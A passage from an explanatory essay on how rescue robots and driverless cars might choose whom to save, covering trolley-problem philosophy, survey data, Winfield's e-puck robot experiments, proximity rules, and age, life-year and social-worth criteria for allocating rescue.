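Kamm replies that people may often impose losses on others that they would not volunteer to bear. Suppose someone in the water has a life preserver that could save five others. He may keep it and live. If he has a spare one, he may throw it to the five and not to a sixth person, who will drown. He imposes on the sixth person a loss he would not accept for himself, and hardly anyone objects. This looks like a serious problem for Thomson's argument, because her premise that we may not impose losses we would not accept ourselves would rule out ordinary rescues of the larger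 group as well as killings.

Kamm offers what she considers a stronger argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to take to save five others. Kamm thinks he should turn it right and let the five die, although the number rule favours turning left. If so, we need to explain why he may kill one to save five in the ordinary case. One difference is that blocking a path only takes away help, whereas the trolley in the ordinary case is heading for the five, but Kamm does not think this difference is a complete answer. She adds a version in which turning right would cut off a life-support machine that the bystander owns and has chosen to let five people use. She thinks he should turn right there too. She tentatively suggests that those five could not complain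 about losing help that he was free to withdraw, whereas the five in the ordinary case would have a complaint if the trolley hit them.

Thomson's later view would have the odd result that a computer driving the trolley would have to turn it, but a computer in a signal box would have to let the five die, even if both had the same view of the track and controlled the same points.

### What people say, and whether it should count

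In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three of the cases. The sacrifice was acceptable to 81 per cent in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The percentages varied between countries, but their order was the same in all 42. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey of philosophers in 2020, 63 per cent favoured turning the trolley and 13 per cent opposed it. Twenty-two per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it.

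In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the agent touches the man, stands next to him, uses muscle power on him and needs his body to stop the trolley. Joshua Greene and colleagues separated these features in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). In some versions, the agent pushed the man with a pole or dropped him through a trapdoor. In another, the agent had to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and would knock a man off on the way, using force on him but not needing his body to stop the trolley. Greene gives the approval rates in his book *Moral Tribes* (2013).

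| How the man dies | Agent's muscles move him | Agent needs his body | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Trapdoor, with the agent on the bridge | No | Yes | 59% |
| Trapdoor, with the agent far away | No | Yes | 63% |
| Knocked off as the agent runs to a switch | Yes | No | 81% |

Among Greene's participants, touching the man or standing near him made almost no difference to approval. Approval was low only when the agent used muscular force on the man and also needed his body to stop the trolley. This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, because a man dropped through a trapdoor is used as a means just as much as one who is pushed. It is also awkward for Kamm, because most participants accepted something very similar to a case she takes to be obviously impermissible, in which a driver topples the man by pressing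 a button.

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used such findings to defend the number rule. A 2001 brain-imaging study by Greene and colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge case engaged regions associated with emotion more than dilemmas like the switch case did. If people condemn the push because close-up violence alarms them, and if using muscular force makes no moral difference, then perhaps we should discount that reaction and save the greater number.

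The argument is reasonable against anyone who relies on the footbridge case alone. But as the philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009, the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, which no brain scan can establish. The findings could also support the opposite conclusion, since Thomson argued in 2008 that people wrongly approve of turning the trolley because it seems a less drastic assault than a push. If she is right, people should trust their reaction to the push but not to the switch. Muscular force also does not seem to explain the surgeon case, since few people would find the killing more acceptable if the surgeon operated by remote control. The experiments weaken the footbridge case as evidence, but they do not show that one may kill whenever doing so reduces the number of deaths.

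### What a program would need

Deng (2015) explains in *The Robot's Dilemma* that to apply the doctrine of double effect, a program would have to predict what happens if it acts and if it doesn't, then work out whether the harm produces the good result or only accompanies it.

The program therefore needs a causal model, which describes which events cause which others. In a simplified version, A is 1 if the machine acts, H is 1 if the one person comes to harm, and S is 1 if the five survive; otherwise each is 0. In every case below, acting makes H and S both 1, and not acting makes them both 0, so the program cannot distinguish the cases by predicting outcomes. It can distinguish them with a counterfactual test, in which it sets A to 1 but H to 0, as if the one person had somehow escaped harm, and then recalculates S.

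| Case | Cause of harm to the one | Cause of the five surviving | S if the machine acts but H is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | H = A | S = A | 1 |
| Hospital gas | H = A | S = A | 1 |
| Footbridge | H = A | S = H | 0 |
| Surgeon | H = A | S = H | 0 |
| Loop | H = A | S = A × H | 0 |

A program that forbids any action with a 0 in the last column follows double effect, including its two unwelcome verdicts. It forbids turning the trolley in the loop case and allows making the lethal gas. The switch and gas cases have identical equations, so to apply Thomson's 1985 solution, the designer would have to add a variable for what is threatening whom. The program could then distinguish a moved trolley from newly released fumes.

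Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist in Lisbon, and Ari Saptawijaya, of the University of Indonesia, have written logic programs that do this kind of reasoning. Their early programs listed the available actions, ruled out any that involved intentional killing, and chose the remaining action that led to the fewest deaths. The two researchers later added counterfactuals, which logical programming languages handle badly. Using a method from Judea Pearl, the program infers the background facts from its observations, changes one fact and derives what would have followed. Pereira told Deng it was as if a program were constantly debugging itself, finding a line to change and predicting the result.

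Pereira and Saptawijaya's program can also apply the doctrine of triple effect, which Kleingeld's *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* attributes to Kamm (2007). The doctrine distinguishes doing something in order to cause harm from doing it because harm will result. In the loop case, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five. He would not turn it if the man on the loop were not there to stop it from coming back, but he need not aim to hit the man. Kamm thinks he is not permitted to give the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hits the man.

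The counterfactual test gives 0 in the loop case with or without the extra push, so it does not distinguish the two versions. The program also needs a record of its own plan that includes the purpose of each step, so that it can check whether any step serves only to bring about the harm. A planner that works through explicit goals and subgoals has such a record, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not.

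Programmers write the causal rules in these programs, including the rule that a heavy man will stop a trolley. A robot in a real station would have to work that out from its sensors, and a mistake about the man's weight would change the result of the test.

### From a bystander to a programmer

Unlike a bystander who happens to be near a switch, a car company builds the vehicle and puts it on the road. Thomson compared the trolley driver to a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, he can't plausibly claim that he merely let them die. It seems equally implausible to say that a driverless car that carries straight on merely lets people die.

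But it is less clear who does the killing when nobody is driving. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses the view of Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves that driverless cars have no beliefs or desires and so are not agents. On their view, only the results of what the cars do can be good or bad, and it would be best if the cars produced the best results. Talbot and his colleagues still resist the conclusion that a car may follow the number rule without restriction, because someone who builds a machine that will kill a person seems to do much the same wrong as someone who kills her directly.

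Woollard thinks that people may need a convention for when a human agent counts as doing what a driverless car does, as they already have for ordinary cars. She is more confident that some restriction is needed. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she adapts one of Kamm's cases. A driverless car is taking an injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. The number rule gives a tie, but Woollard thinks that the car should clearly have to stop.

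Kamm imagined a similar case in 1996 involving a driverless ambulance, which Nyholm (2023) describes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The ambulance's makers must program it in advance either always to put speed first, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. If always putting speed first saved more people than it killed, the number rule would favour it. People who did not know whether they would be patients or pedestrians might even agree to it, just as they might agree to the survival lottery.

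In 2020, Kamm argued that people had carried the trolley problem over to cars too quickly. Philosophers designed the trolley cases so that nobody at risk is to blame for the danger. In a real crash, one person may have caused the danger by driving recklessly or stepping out without looking, and that person may be liable to bear more of the harm. A programmer who copies the verdict from the bystander case ignores that liability. Kamm also pointed out that many invented car crashes, such as a choice between hitting three grandfathers and hitting four toddlers, do not address the philosophers' question of when someone may kill a person who was safe in order to save others.

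Kamm's lectures still suggest that a carmaker could not justify every manoeuvre by showing that its car would otherwise have killed more people, because she argued that even a driver about to kill five people may save them only in certain ways. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a driverless version of the footbridge case, in which an empty, out-of-control car will hit five pedestrians unless another car, with one passenger inside, drives into it. If Kamm is right about the footbridge, the second car may not sacrifice its passenger to stop the first, even if the same company made both cars.

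## Saving whoever is nearest

A rescuer can follow the proximity rule by working out who is nearest, without counting people or knowing their ages. But there are at least four ways to measure nearness, and each could lead the rescuer to a different person.

### Four measures of nearness

"Nearest" can mean physically closest, likely to be harmed soonest, closest in relationship to the rescuer, or on the path the machine is already following. Suppose a household robot can save only one of four people from a building filling with smoke. Each is alone, so the rule of saving the most people gives a tie.

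| | Distance from the robot | Time until smoke arrives | Relationship to the robot | On its present route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | **5 m** | 9 minutes | None | No |
| Visitor | 20 m | **3 minutes** | None | No |
| Owner | 25 m | 7 minutes | **Owns it** | No |
| Plumber | 15 m | 5 minutes | None | **Yes** |

The robot goes to the neighbour if its programmer defined "nearest" by distance, to the visitor if by time until harm, to the owner if by relationship, and to the plumber if by the robot's current route.

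Choosing by time until harm has an advantage over choosing by distance when the robot can make several trips. If each rescue takes two minutes, the robot can save all four people by going in order of urgency, bringing out the last, the neighbour, after eight minutes. If it goes in order of distance, it is still fetching the plumber when the smoke reaches the visitor. Urgency is useful here because it saves more people. When the robot has time for only one rescue, going to the most urgent case saves no more people than going to anyone else.

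A rescue machine that stays on its route avoids the delay of turning round, but it also favours whoever it happened to be heading for. Staying on course has the opposite effect in a car, because the car will hit the person in its path. A rule against swerving, which many people accept, therefore protects everyone else.

### A robot between two victims

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues Blum and Liu tested what a real machine does when two victims are equally near (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, the A-robot, named after Asimov, had to cross an arena to reach a goal. Another, the H-robot, stood in for a human. The danger was a virtual hole, a square with 60-centimetre sides. A motion-tracking system gave the A-robot the positions of the hole and the H-robot. The H-robot could not detect the hole and drove straight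 at it. The A-robot could save it by getting in its way, which would make the H-robot turn aside to avoid a collision.

The A-robot's control system included a consequence engine, a simulator that predicted the result of each possible action. It ran every half second on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in half a second. Each simulation covered the next ten seconds, so the engine could test about thirty actions.

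Winfield and his colleagues explained the choice with a simplified case in which a human is walking towards a hole and a robot has four possible actions. The program scores the danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
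| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The robot then takes an action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her. This rule comes close to Asimov's First Law, including its clause about inaction.

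In the actual runs, the researchers used a formula to score a grid of about thirty destinations. Destinations near the A-robot's goal scored well, but those near an H-robot scored better when the simulation showed that H-robot in danger.

The A-robot always avoided the hole when it was alone and always saved the H-robot when there was only one. The researchers then added a second H-robot and placed both the same distance from the hole, pointing towards it. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs of this test in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post that shares the paper's title. The A-robot saved one H-robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

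The robot saved 22 of 66 H-robots. Winfield thought there was clearly time to save one even in the runs where both fell in. If so, a robot that picked one at the start and kept heading for it should have saved at least 33.

### Why the robot dithered

Videos of the failed runs showed what Winfield calls dithering. The A-robot set off towards one H-robot, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The engine recalculated everything each half second, so, as Winfield told the Australian engineering magazine Create Digital, the robot could change its decision just as often. It had no short-term memory of its earlier choices, so when the two H-robots were in almost equal danger, a tiny change in the scores could reverse its course.

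Equally small differences produced the successes. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one H-robot before the other. The A-robot usually went first to the slightly closer one. Once that one was safe, the A-robot had only one left to save, as in the earlier trial, and three times it reached it soon enough. Chance differences in distance and timing had much the same effect as a proximity rule, though nobody had programmed one.

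A deliberate proximity rule might have prevented the dithering if it measured distance. When the robot heads for the victim fewer metres away, each step usually brings it closer to that victim, which reinforces the choice. With a rule based on time until harm, the robot could still dither. Its approach does not change how soon a victim will reach the hole until the robot gets in the way, so two nearly equal times could swap order at every calculation.

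The researchers deliberately did not add a tie-breaker. They thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one, and Winfield wrote that ethicists should decide it. He also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. His caution is understandable, but a robot without a tie-breaker still has to move somewhere, and in 14 runs the result was the worst possible.

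One remedy is to make the robot commit to its choice, and another is to have it pick at random. A reader commenting on Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov combined the two in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*. If one of Asimov's later robots finds two options exactly equally bad, it chooses one at random and sticks to it.

A robot that commits to one choice loses the benefit of constant recalculation. The simulator assumed that an H-robot would continue in a straight line, which was never quite true, and fresh calculations corrected the error as the A-robot approached. A robot that ignored all new information might also chase someone who had already turned back. A programmer could let the robot switch only when the other choice becomes clearly better, but she would have to decide how much better. Picking at random can break a tie, but the programmer must still decide whether an adult and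 a child are tied.

Without a random choice, a program can consistently favour one person even though its rules treat everyone alike. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the experiment in software on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre and two simulated humans. Their robot kept only the actions that were best for the humans, then kept those that were best for itself, and finally took whichever brought it closest to its goal. The program classed both humans as the same type and ranked neither above the other.

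Dennis and her colleagues used software that checks every possible run of a program to prove that neither human ever fell into the hole if the robot registered that the human was in danger and had a safe path to them. The first human was always safe, but the second was not. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. When both humans then moved towards the hole, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The robot's unrelated errand therefore determined whom it could save. Dennis and her colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the squares it could safely reach that were equally far from the hole.

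These were all laboratory experiments. Winfield (2025) wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that there were still no ethical robots in the real world.

### Whether distance matters in itself

The main philosophical argument about distance began with famine relief. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer was writing while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and medical care, and he thought people in rich countries had the same kind of duty to them. He saw no moral difference between helping someone ten yards away and helping someone ten thousand miles away.

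Singer defended this claim only briefly. He accepted that we are more likely to help people near us, but thought that any principle of impartiality or equality forbids us to treat someone worse merely because they are far away. This argument seems too quick, because a rule that everyone should help whoever is nearest to them applies to all rescuers alike and singles out no particular person, so it is impartial in at least one sense.

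Frances Kamm argues that distance matters to the duty to help strangers. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes one of her cases in his lecture slides. A visitor to a foreign country is the only person who knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of it. The visitor can save one child by putting the $500 in their pocket into a machine that will certainly scoop him out. In the companion case, only the distance differs. The children are drowning close by, but the cost, the certainty of success and the lack of other helpers are the same. Many people judge that it would be worse to do nothing in the near case.

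A follower of Singer can reply that distance misleads people here, but people may not be responding to distance at all. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, point out that when a victim is nearby, we usually also have more direct information, belong to the same group or have a better chance of helping. In five experiments that separated distance from these factors, they found that distance itself did not affect people's sense of obligation. Kamm could still be right, since a majority can overlook something that matters, but her argument relies on people reacting to her cases as she does.

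Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, adds that a rescuer can be near to or far from things other than the victim. Suppose a fire officer in another city operates the robot in the three-room case. The robot is five metres from the woman in Room A, while the officer is hundreds of kilometres from everyone in the building. If nearness to a victim creates a stronger duty, the designer has to decide whether to measure distance from the officer or from the robot.

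Even if distance matters, it may not matter enough to send the robot to Room A. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes features that give us a reason to act from features that only strengthen a reason we already have. Nearness can at most strengthen a reason, since we have no reason to rescue someone who is nearby but safe. If claims can be added together, the claim of the woman in Room A outweighs those of the three people in Room B only if being fifteen metres closer makes hers more than three times as strong as each of theirs, which is very hard to believe.

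### Nearness as a sign of success

Singer did allow one reason for helping nearby people first, which is that we may be better able to judge and meet their needs. He thought fast communication and transport had largely removed this advantage in famine relief. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) again accepted that distance can affect how certain we are that help will reach the right person and do any good.

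On this view, a rescue robot should use distance only to estimate its chance of success, much as transplant services may consider how far an organ has to travel because it deteriorates on the way. Suppose the robot can try to save one person 5 m away, with a 90 per cent chance of success, or another person 20 m away, with a 60 per cent chance. Under the number rule, the robot would already choose the nearer person. If a locked door reduced the nearer person's chance to 50 per cent, the robot would choose the other person under the number rule, but would still choose the nearer one under a rule based on distance. Giving weight to nearness as well as to the probabilities would count the same advantage twice.

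Designers may still have reason to program distance directly, because a robot can measure metres fairly well but its estimates of success may be little better than guesses. If those estimates are bad enough, going to the nearest person could save more people than relying on them. Designers could test this by simulating many fires and counting the survivors under each rule.

### Passengers first

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, made a similar appeal to certainty. He told *Car and Driver* that the company's future autonomous cars would give priority to the people inside them. "Save the one in the car," he said, according to *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016). He explained that a car could sacrifice itself to spare other people, but nobody knows what would happen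 to them afterwards, "so you save the ones you know you can save."

A little algebra shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a car will kill n pedestrians if it stays on course, leaving its passenger unharmed. If it swerves into a barrier, the passenger dies with probability q and each pedestrian survives with probability p. Staying on course costs n lives, and swerving costs q + n(1 − p) on average. Swerving therefore leads to fewer expected deaths whenever

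np > q.

If swerving is certain to kill the passenger, the number rule never favours swerving to save a single pedestrian, because the expected number of pedestrians saved can't be greater than one. With ten pedestrians, it favours swerving whenever this gives each of them more than a 10 per cent chance of survival. Seat belts and airbags give passengers protection that pedestrians lack. If the passenger has only a 20 per cent chance of dying, swerving is better even for one pedestrian, provided that it gives him more than a 20 per cent chance of survival. Uncertainty is a good reason to compare these chances, but it does not justify always putting the passenger first.

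A carmaker might instead defend putting the passenger first by appealing to their relationship, since the passenger may also be its customer. Parfit allows people to put their own lives first, which might cover a driver who saves herself rather than a stranger, but a company that writes the rule years in advance is not saving its own life. One could answer that the car acts on its owner's behalf, as a bodyguard would, but even a bodyguard may not pull a bystander into the path of a bullet to protect a client.

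Kamm's defence of nearness concerns helping strangers, so it does not support the carmaker either. She notes that people do not generally think they have a stronger duty not to harm nearby strangers than distant ones. A passenger gains no special protection from being closer to the car's computer than any pedestrian is.

By 20 October Mercedes had disowned the policy and was insisting that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, its parent company, Daimler, said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. Daimler denied having made any decision in favour of occupants and said that German law did not allow it to favour one person over another. It said it was concentrating on avoiding such dilemmas altogether. Von Hugo had likewise said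 in the interview that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing these situations. Prevention is sensible, but if it fails, the car still has to brake, swerve or stay on course, and Daimler did not say how the car would choose.

Jalopnik thought Mercedes couldn't win. Promising to protect occupants sounded almost monstrous, particularly from a company whose customers are mostly rich, but promising to protect pedestrians meant telling buyers that their own car might kill them.

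### Approving of a car and buying one

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan also found reluctance among buyers in research they published in *Science* in 2016. As Morris summarises it, people believed in the abstract that driverless cars should save as many lives as possible, but most said they would not buy a car that might risk their own lives to save others.

These answers are consistent, and they reflect the same conflict between self-interest and everyone's safety that led Gogoll and Müller to recommend one compulsory setting for all cars. But a compulsory setting could cause more deaths if it led people to keep driving themselves. Suppose a city would have 100 road deaths a year if everyone drove, 20 if everyone used driverless cars that minimised deaths, and 22 if everyone used driverless cars that put passengers first, and that deaths change in proportion to the number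 of people who switch. If 80 per cent of drivers would switch to cars that put passengers first, the city would have 37.6 deaths a year (0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 100). If only 40 per cent would switch to cars that minimised deaths, it would have 68 (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100). A government that wanted the fewest deaths would then allow cars that put passengers first.

All these figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on how many people the compulsory setting would put off. In this example, the setting would save more lives only if more than 78 per cent of drivers still switched. Surveys may predict that share poorly. When Bonnefon and his colleagues ran theirs, hardly anyone could buy a driverless car, and people may worry less about a crash setting when they order a taxi than when they choose a car for their family.

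## Saving the lives judged most valuable

A rescuer who follows the value rule has to choose which feature gives one life priority over another. The main candidates are age, expected years left, chance of survival, usefulness to others and innocence. Someone who favours one of these can think that some people have a stronger claim to rescue when a rescuer can't save everyone, without believing that anyone matters less.

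### Five features in three rooms

The people in the original three-room case differ only in age, but age affects how long they can expect to live. Suppose the 40-year-old woman has 43 years left, each 75-year-old has 12 and each 10-year-old has 72.

| | Room A (one woman aged 40) | Room B (three people aged 75) | Room C (two children aged 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of each person | 40 | 75 | **10** |
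| Expected years left, each | 43 | 12 | **72** |
| Expected years left, in total | 43 | 36 | **144** |

The robot goes to Room C whether it looks for the youngest people or for those with the most years left. The other features make no difference unless the case includes more details. If the three people in Room B started the fire, a robot that favours the innocent will not go there. If the woman in Room A is a paramedic who will go on to save three people outside the building, going to her leads to five deaths, going to Room B to six and going to Room C to seven. Her usefulness matters here only because more people survive, so the number rule would also send the robot to her. The number rule already accounts for the chance of survival.

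Saving the youngest and saving the most years of life can lead to different choices when the numbers in the rooms change. Suppose there are four women of 40 in Room A and five people of 75 in Room B. The women have 172 years left between them, the older people have 60, and the children in Room C still have 144. A robot that saves the youngest goes to Room C, one that saves the most life-years goes to Room A, and one that saves the most people goes to Room B. A robot that averaged the years in each room instead of adding them would save the children, however many 40-year-olds were in Room A.

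### Youth and the fair innings

The best-known argument for saving the young is the fair innings argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, described the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, often put at seventy years. Someone who dies sooner has missed part of their fair innings, and any years beyond it are more than they were entitled to. By this measure, the woman in Room A is 30 years short and each child is 60 years short, while the people in Room B have already had their share.

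Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that the young are worse off because they have had the least life. They also respond to the objection that favouring the young is like favouring one sex or race. Everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that puts 25-year-olds first can treat people equally over their whole lives. A prudent person might choose such a rule, since more protection early in life would improve her chances of reaching old age.

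This argument works well for people who live their whole lives under the rule, but less well for anyone already old when the rule begins. If a woman is 75 when her fire service buys its first robot, the robot will rescue her last, although no robot gave her priority when she was young.

The fair innings rule also gives strange results near its limit. A robot that ranked people only by how far they fell short of seventy years would save one person of 69 before a hundred people of 71. Putting the youngest first without a limit avoids this, but then a newborn comes before everyone. Persad and colleagues think it is worse for a woman of 20 to die than for a girl of two months, because the woman has plans of her own and other people have already invested in her. Many people share that judgment, but it conflicts with the rule that whoever has lived least comes first.

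### Life-years and disability

A rescue gives people more time, so it seems reasonable to ask how much more. Counting life-years also takes into account how many people are saved, unlike a rule of saving the youngest person. In the original three-room case, Room B would have to hold thirteen people aged 75 to outweigh the two children.

Persad and colleagues give a harder example, in which a rescuer can save either one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would each live another 10. Counting life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30, even though two more people die. Persad and colleagues think it unclear which choice is right. They also object that adding up life-years ignores how the years are distributed. An extra year seems to matter more to someone who would otherwise die young than to someone who has already lived 80 years.

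Disabled people have a further reason to object. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Persad and colleagues cite a scale used in Britain's National Health Service on which a year with moderately impaired mobility counted as 0.85 of a healthy one. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and one has impaired mobility. The robot would count 34 QALYs for that person and 40 for the other, so it would always leave the disabled person behind. But someone who is used to a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone else does.

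Counting every year equally also has an awkward consequence, which philosophers call the QALY trap. If a year with a disability is worth less than a healthy year, saving a disabled person's life does less good than saving someone else's, but if the two years are worth the same, curing the disability seems to do no good. Tyler John, Joseph Millum and David Wasserman try to escape the trap by giving moderate extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, according to the summary of their paper in University at Buffalo's *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources*. In the example above, a weight of about 1.18 would make the disabled person's 34 QALYs equal to the other person's 40, and a higher weight would favour the disabled person.

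A designer could leave out quality of life and count only years. The robot would then treat a wheelchair user like anyone else with the same life expectancy, but it would still put people last if their disability shortened their lives.

### Usefulness and the Seattle committee

In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle had to decide whose life was worth saving. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, had devised a Teflon tube that let doctors connect a patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly, so people with permanent kidney failure could survive. But there were far too few machines. According to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, doctors first applied medical criteria, which excluded diabetics and anyone under 18 or over 45. The remaining cases went to the committee, which consisted of seven unpaid, anonymous members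 of the public: a lawyer, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a minister, a government worker and a surgeon.

*God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) says the committee's main criterion was social worth, meaning what a patient was likely to contribute to society. The members asked whether candidates had jobs, dependent children, an education and a record of achievement, according to Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011). Christopher Blagg, a Seattle kidney doctor, estimates that the committee considered 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and turned down 20.

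The strongest argument for considering social worth is that a death also harms other people. If a mother of three dies, her children lose their mother, and a simple count of deaths leaves that out. Blagg also defends the committee by arguing that somebody had to choose. But a lottery could have chosen among the medically suitable patients, and the committee went well beyond protecting children. Critics complained that middle-class people were selecting patients like themselves. Persad and colleagues quote a 1968 remark that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Thoreau, the author of *Walden*, never married and lived for two years in a cabin by a pond, so he would have fared badly under the committee's criteria of family and steady employment.

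The age limit excluded a 16-year-old girl in 1964. An engineering professor who knew her father worked evenings and weekends with his team, and in three months they built a dialysis machine she could use at home. The machine helped make treatment less scarce, though a girl whose father had no such friend would probably have died. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis, which largely removed the need to choose between patients. But selection by social worth has returned elsewhere. CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn* describes a South African committee that applied similar criteria to 2,442 patients.

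Doctors now mostly distinguish social worth from medical benefit. *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, allows them to consider how likely a treatment is to work and how long the benefit will last, but not social worth. Persad and colleagues make one exception, for people whom others need in order to survive. In a flu pandemic, for example, the workers who make the vaccine might get it first. The paramedic in Room A has the same kind of claim to priority.

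A carmaker could end up ranking people by social worth without intending to, whereas the Seattle committee did so knowingly. If its cars minimised the damages it had to pay, they might hit an elderly driver rather than a young investment banker, because the banker's family could sue for more lost wages. Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder* raises this possibility, and the law professor Michael Cahill suggests in the same article that a car could choose to hit the cheaper of two vehicles.

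### Eight principles and the complete lives system

Persad and colleagues reviewed eight simple principles for allocating scarce treatments. They called a principle insufficient if it ignores something relevant, and flawed if it considers something irrelevant. An insufficient principle can still be useful as part of a larger system, but they would exclude a flawed one.

| Principle | Main objection | Verdict |
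|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Treats a gain of 40 years like a gain of 4 months | Insufficient |
| First come, first served | Favours people with money and connections | Flawed |
| Sickest first | Ignores how much treatment will help, and who will be sicker later | Flawed |
| Youngest first | Puts infants before young adults | Insufficient |
| Most lives | Ignores how long people have lived or will live | Insufficient |
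| Most life-years | Ignores who gets the years | Insufficient |
| Future usefulness | People disagree about who is useful | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Reward for past service | Requires intrusive inquiries | Only for serious sacrifices by people who are hard to replace |

Their alternative, the complete lives system, combines youth, life-years, number of lives and lotteries, and also counts usefulness during public health emergencies. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, with less for younger children and older adults. The two ten-year-olds in Room C rank slightly below this group, while the woman in Room A is at the upper end of its age range. But saving the children would allow two people rather than one to live a complete life, so Room C probably still takes priority under this system.

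One objection is that giving priority to young adults amounts to ranking people by social worth, since the priority depends partly on what society has invested in them. If investment matters, perhaps a trained diplomat should come before a labourer. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, reply that they count only the care and education that everyone is entitled to by a given age, so a poor adolescent ranks equally with a rich one. This answers the point about the diplomat, but it doesn't explain why a young child should have a weaker claim because society has not yet had time to give her what it owes her.

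The philosophers Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar objected that the system has no method for balancing its principles when they conflict. Persad and colleagues accept that it gives no exact answers. When the choice is between one person of 20 who would live four more years and two people of 55 who would live two more years each, they favour the younger person but say that a lottery might also be appropriate. Guidance like this is exact enough for a hospital committee but not for a programmer.

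Kerstein and Bognar's own method compares one option's lead in life-years with the other's lead in lives. With two options, this amounts to multiplying the number of people saved by the total years they have left and choosing the larger product. In the original three-room case, the products are 43 for Room A, 108 for Room B and 288 for Room C. But Persad and colleagues point out that the method favors saving eighty people for one week each over saving two people for thirty years each. Counting a week as 0.02 years, the products are 80 × 1.6 = 128 and 2 × 60 = 120. The formula gives a definite answer here, but one that is hard to accept.

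### One innocent person or two culprits

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (*Innocence over utilitarianism*, 2023) tested whether people care more about innocence or the number of lives saved. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. The researchers ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey with about 19,000 respondents.

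In the first experiment, participants approved of the robot more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference for a human lifeguard was only about 0.3 points, which could have been chance. The web survey, run with the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio, asked only about a robot, and respondents rated each choice from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (very acceptable). It also included a version in which a motor fault caused the crash, so nobody was to blame.

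| Cause of the crash | Robot saves the fisherman | Robot saves the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
| The motorboaters were drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| The motor failed | 4.93 | 5.10 |

The preference narrowly reversed when nobody was to blame. Everyone in the survey saw the two versions in the same order, which may have affected the result. The reversal was clearer in a later experiment, where participants thought it better to save two people than one when all three were innocent or all three were drunk. This suggests that they wanted to protect the innocent rather than punish the guilty, because they still preferred to save more people when everyone was at fault.

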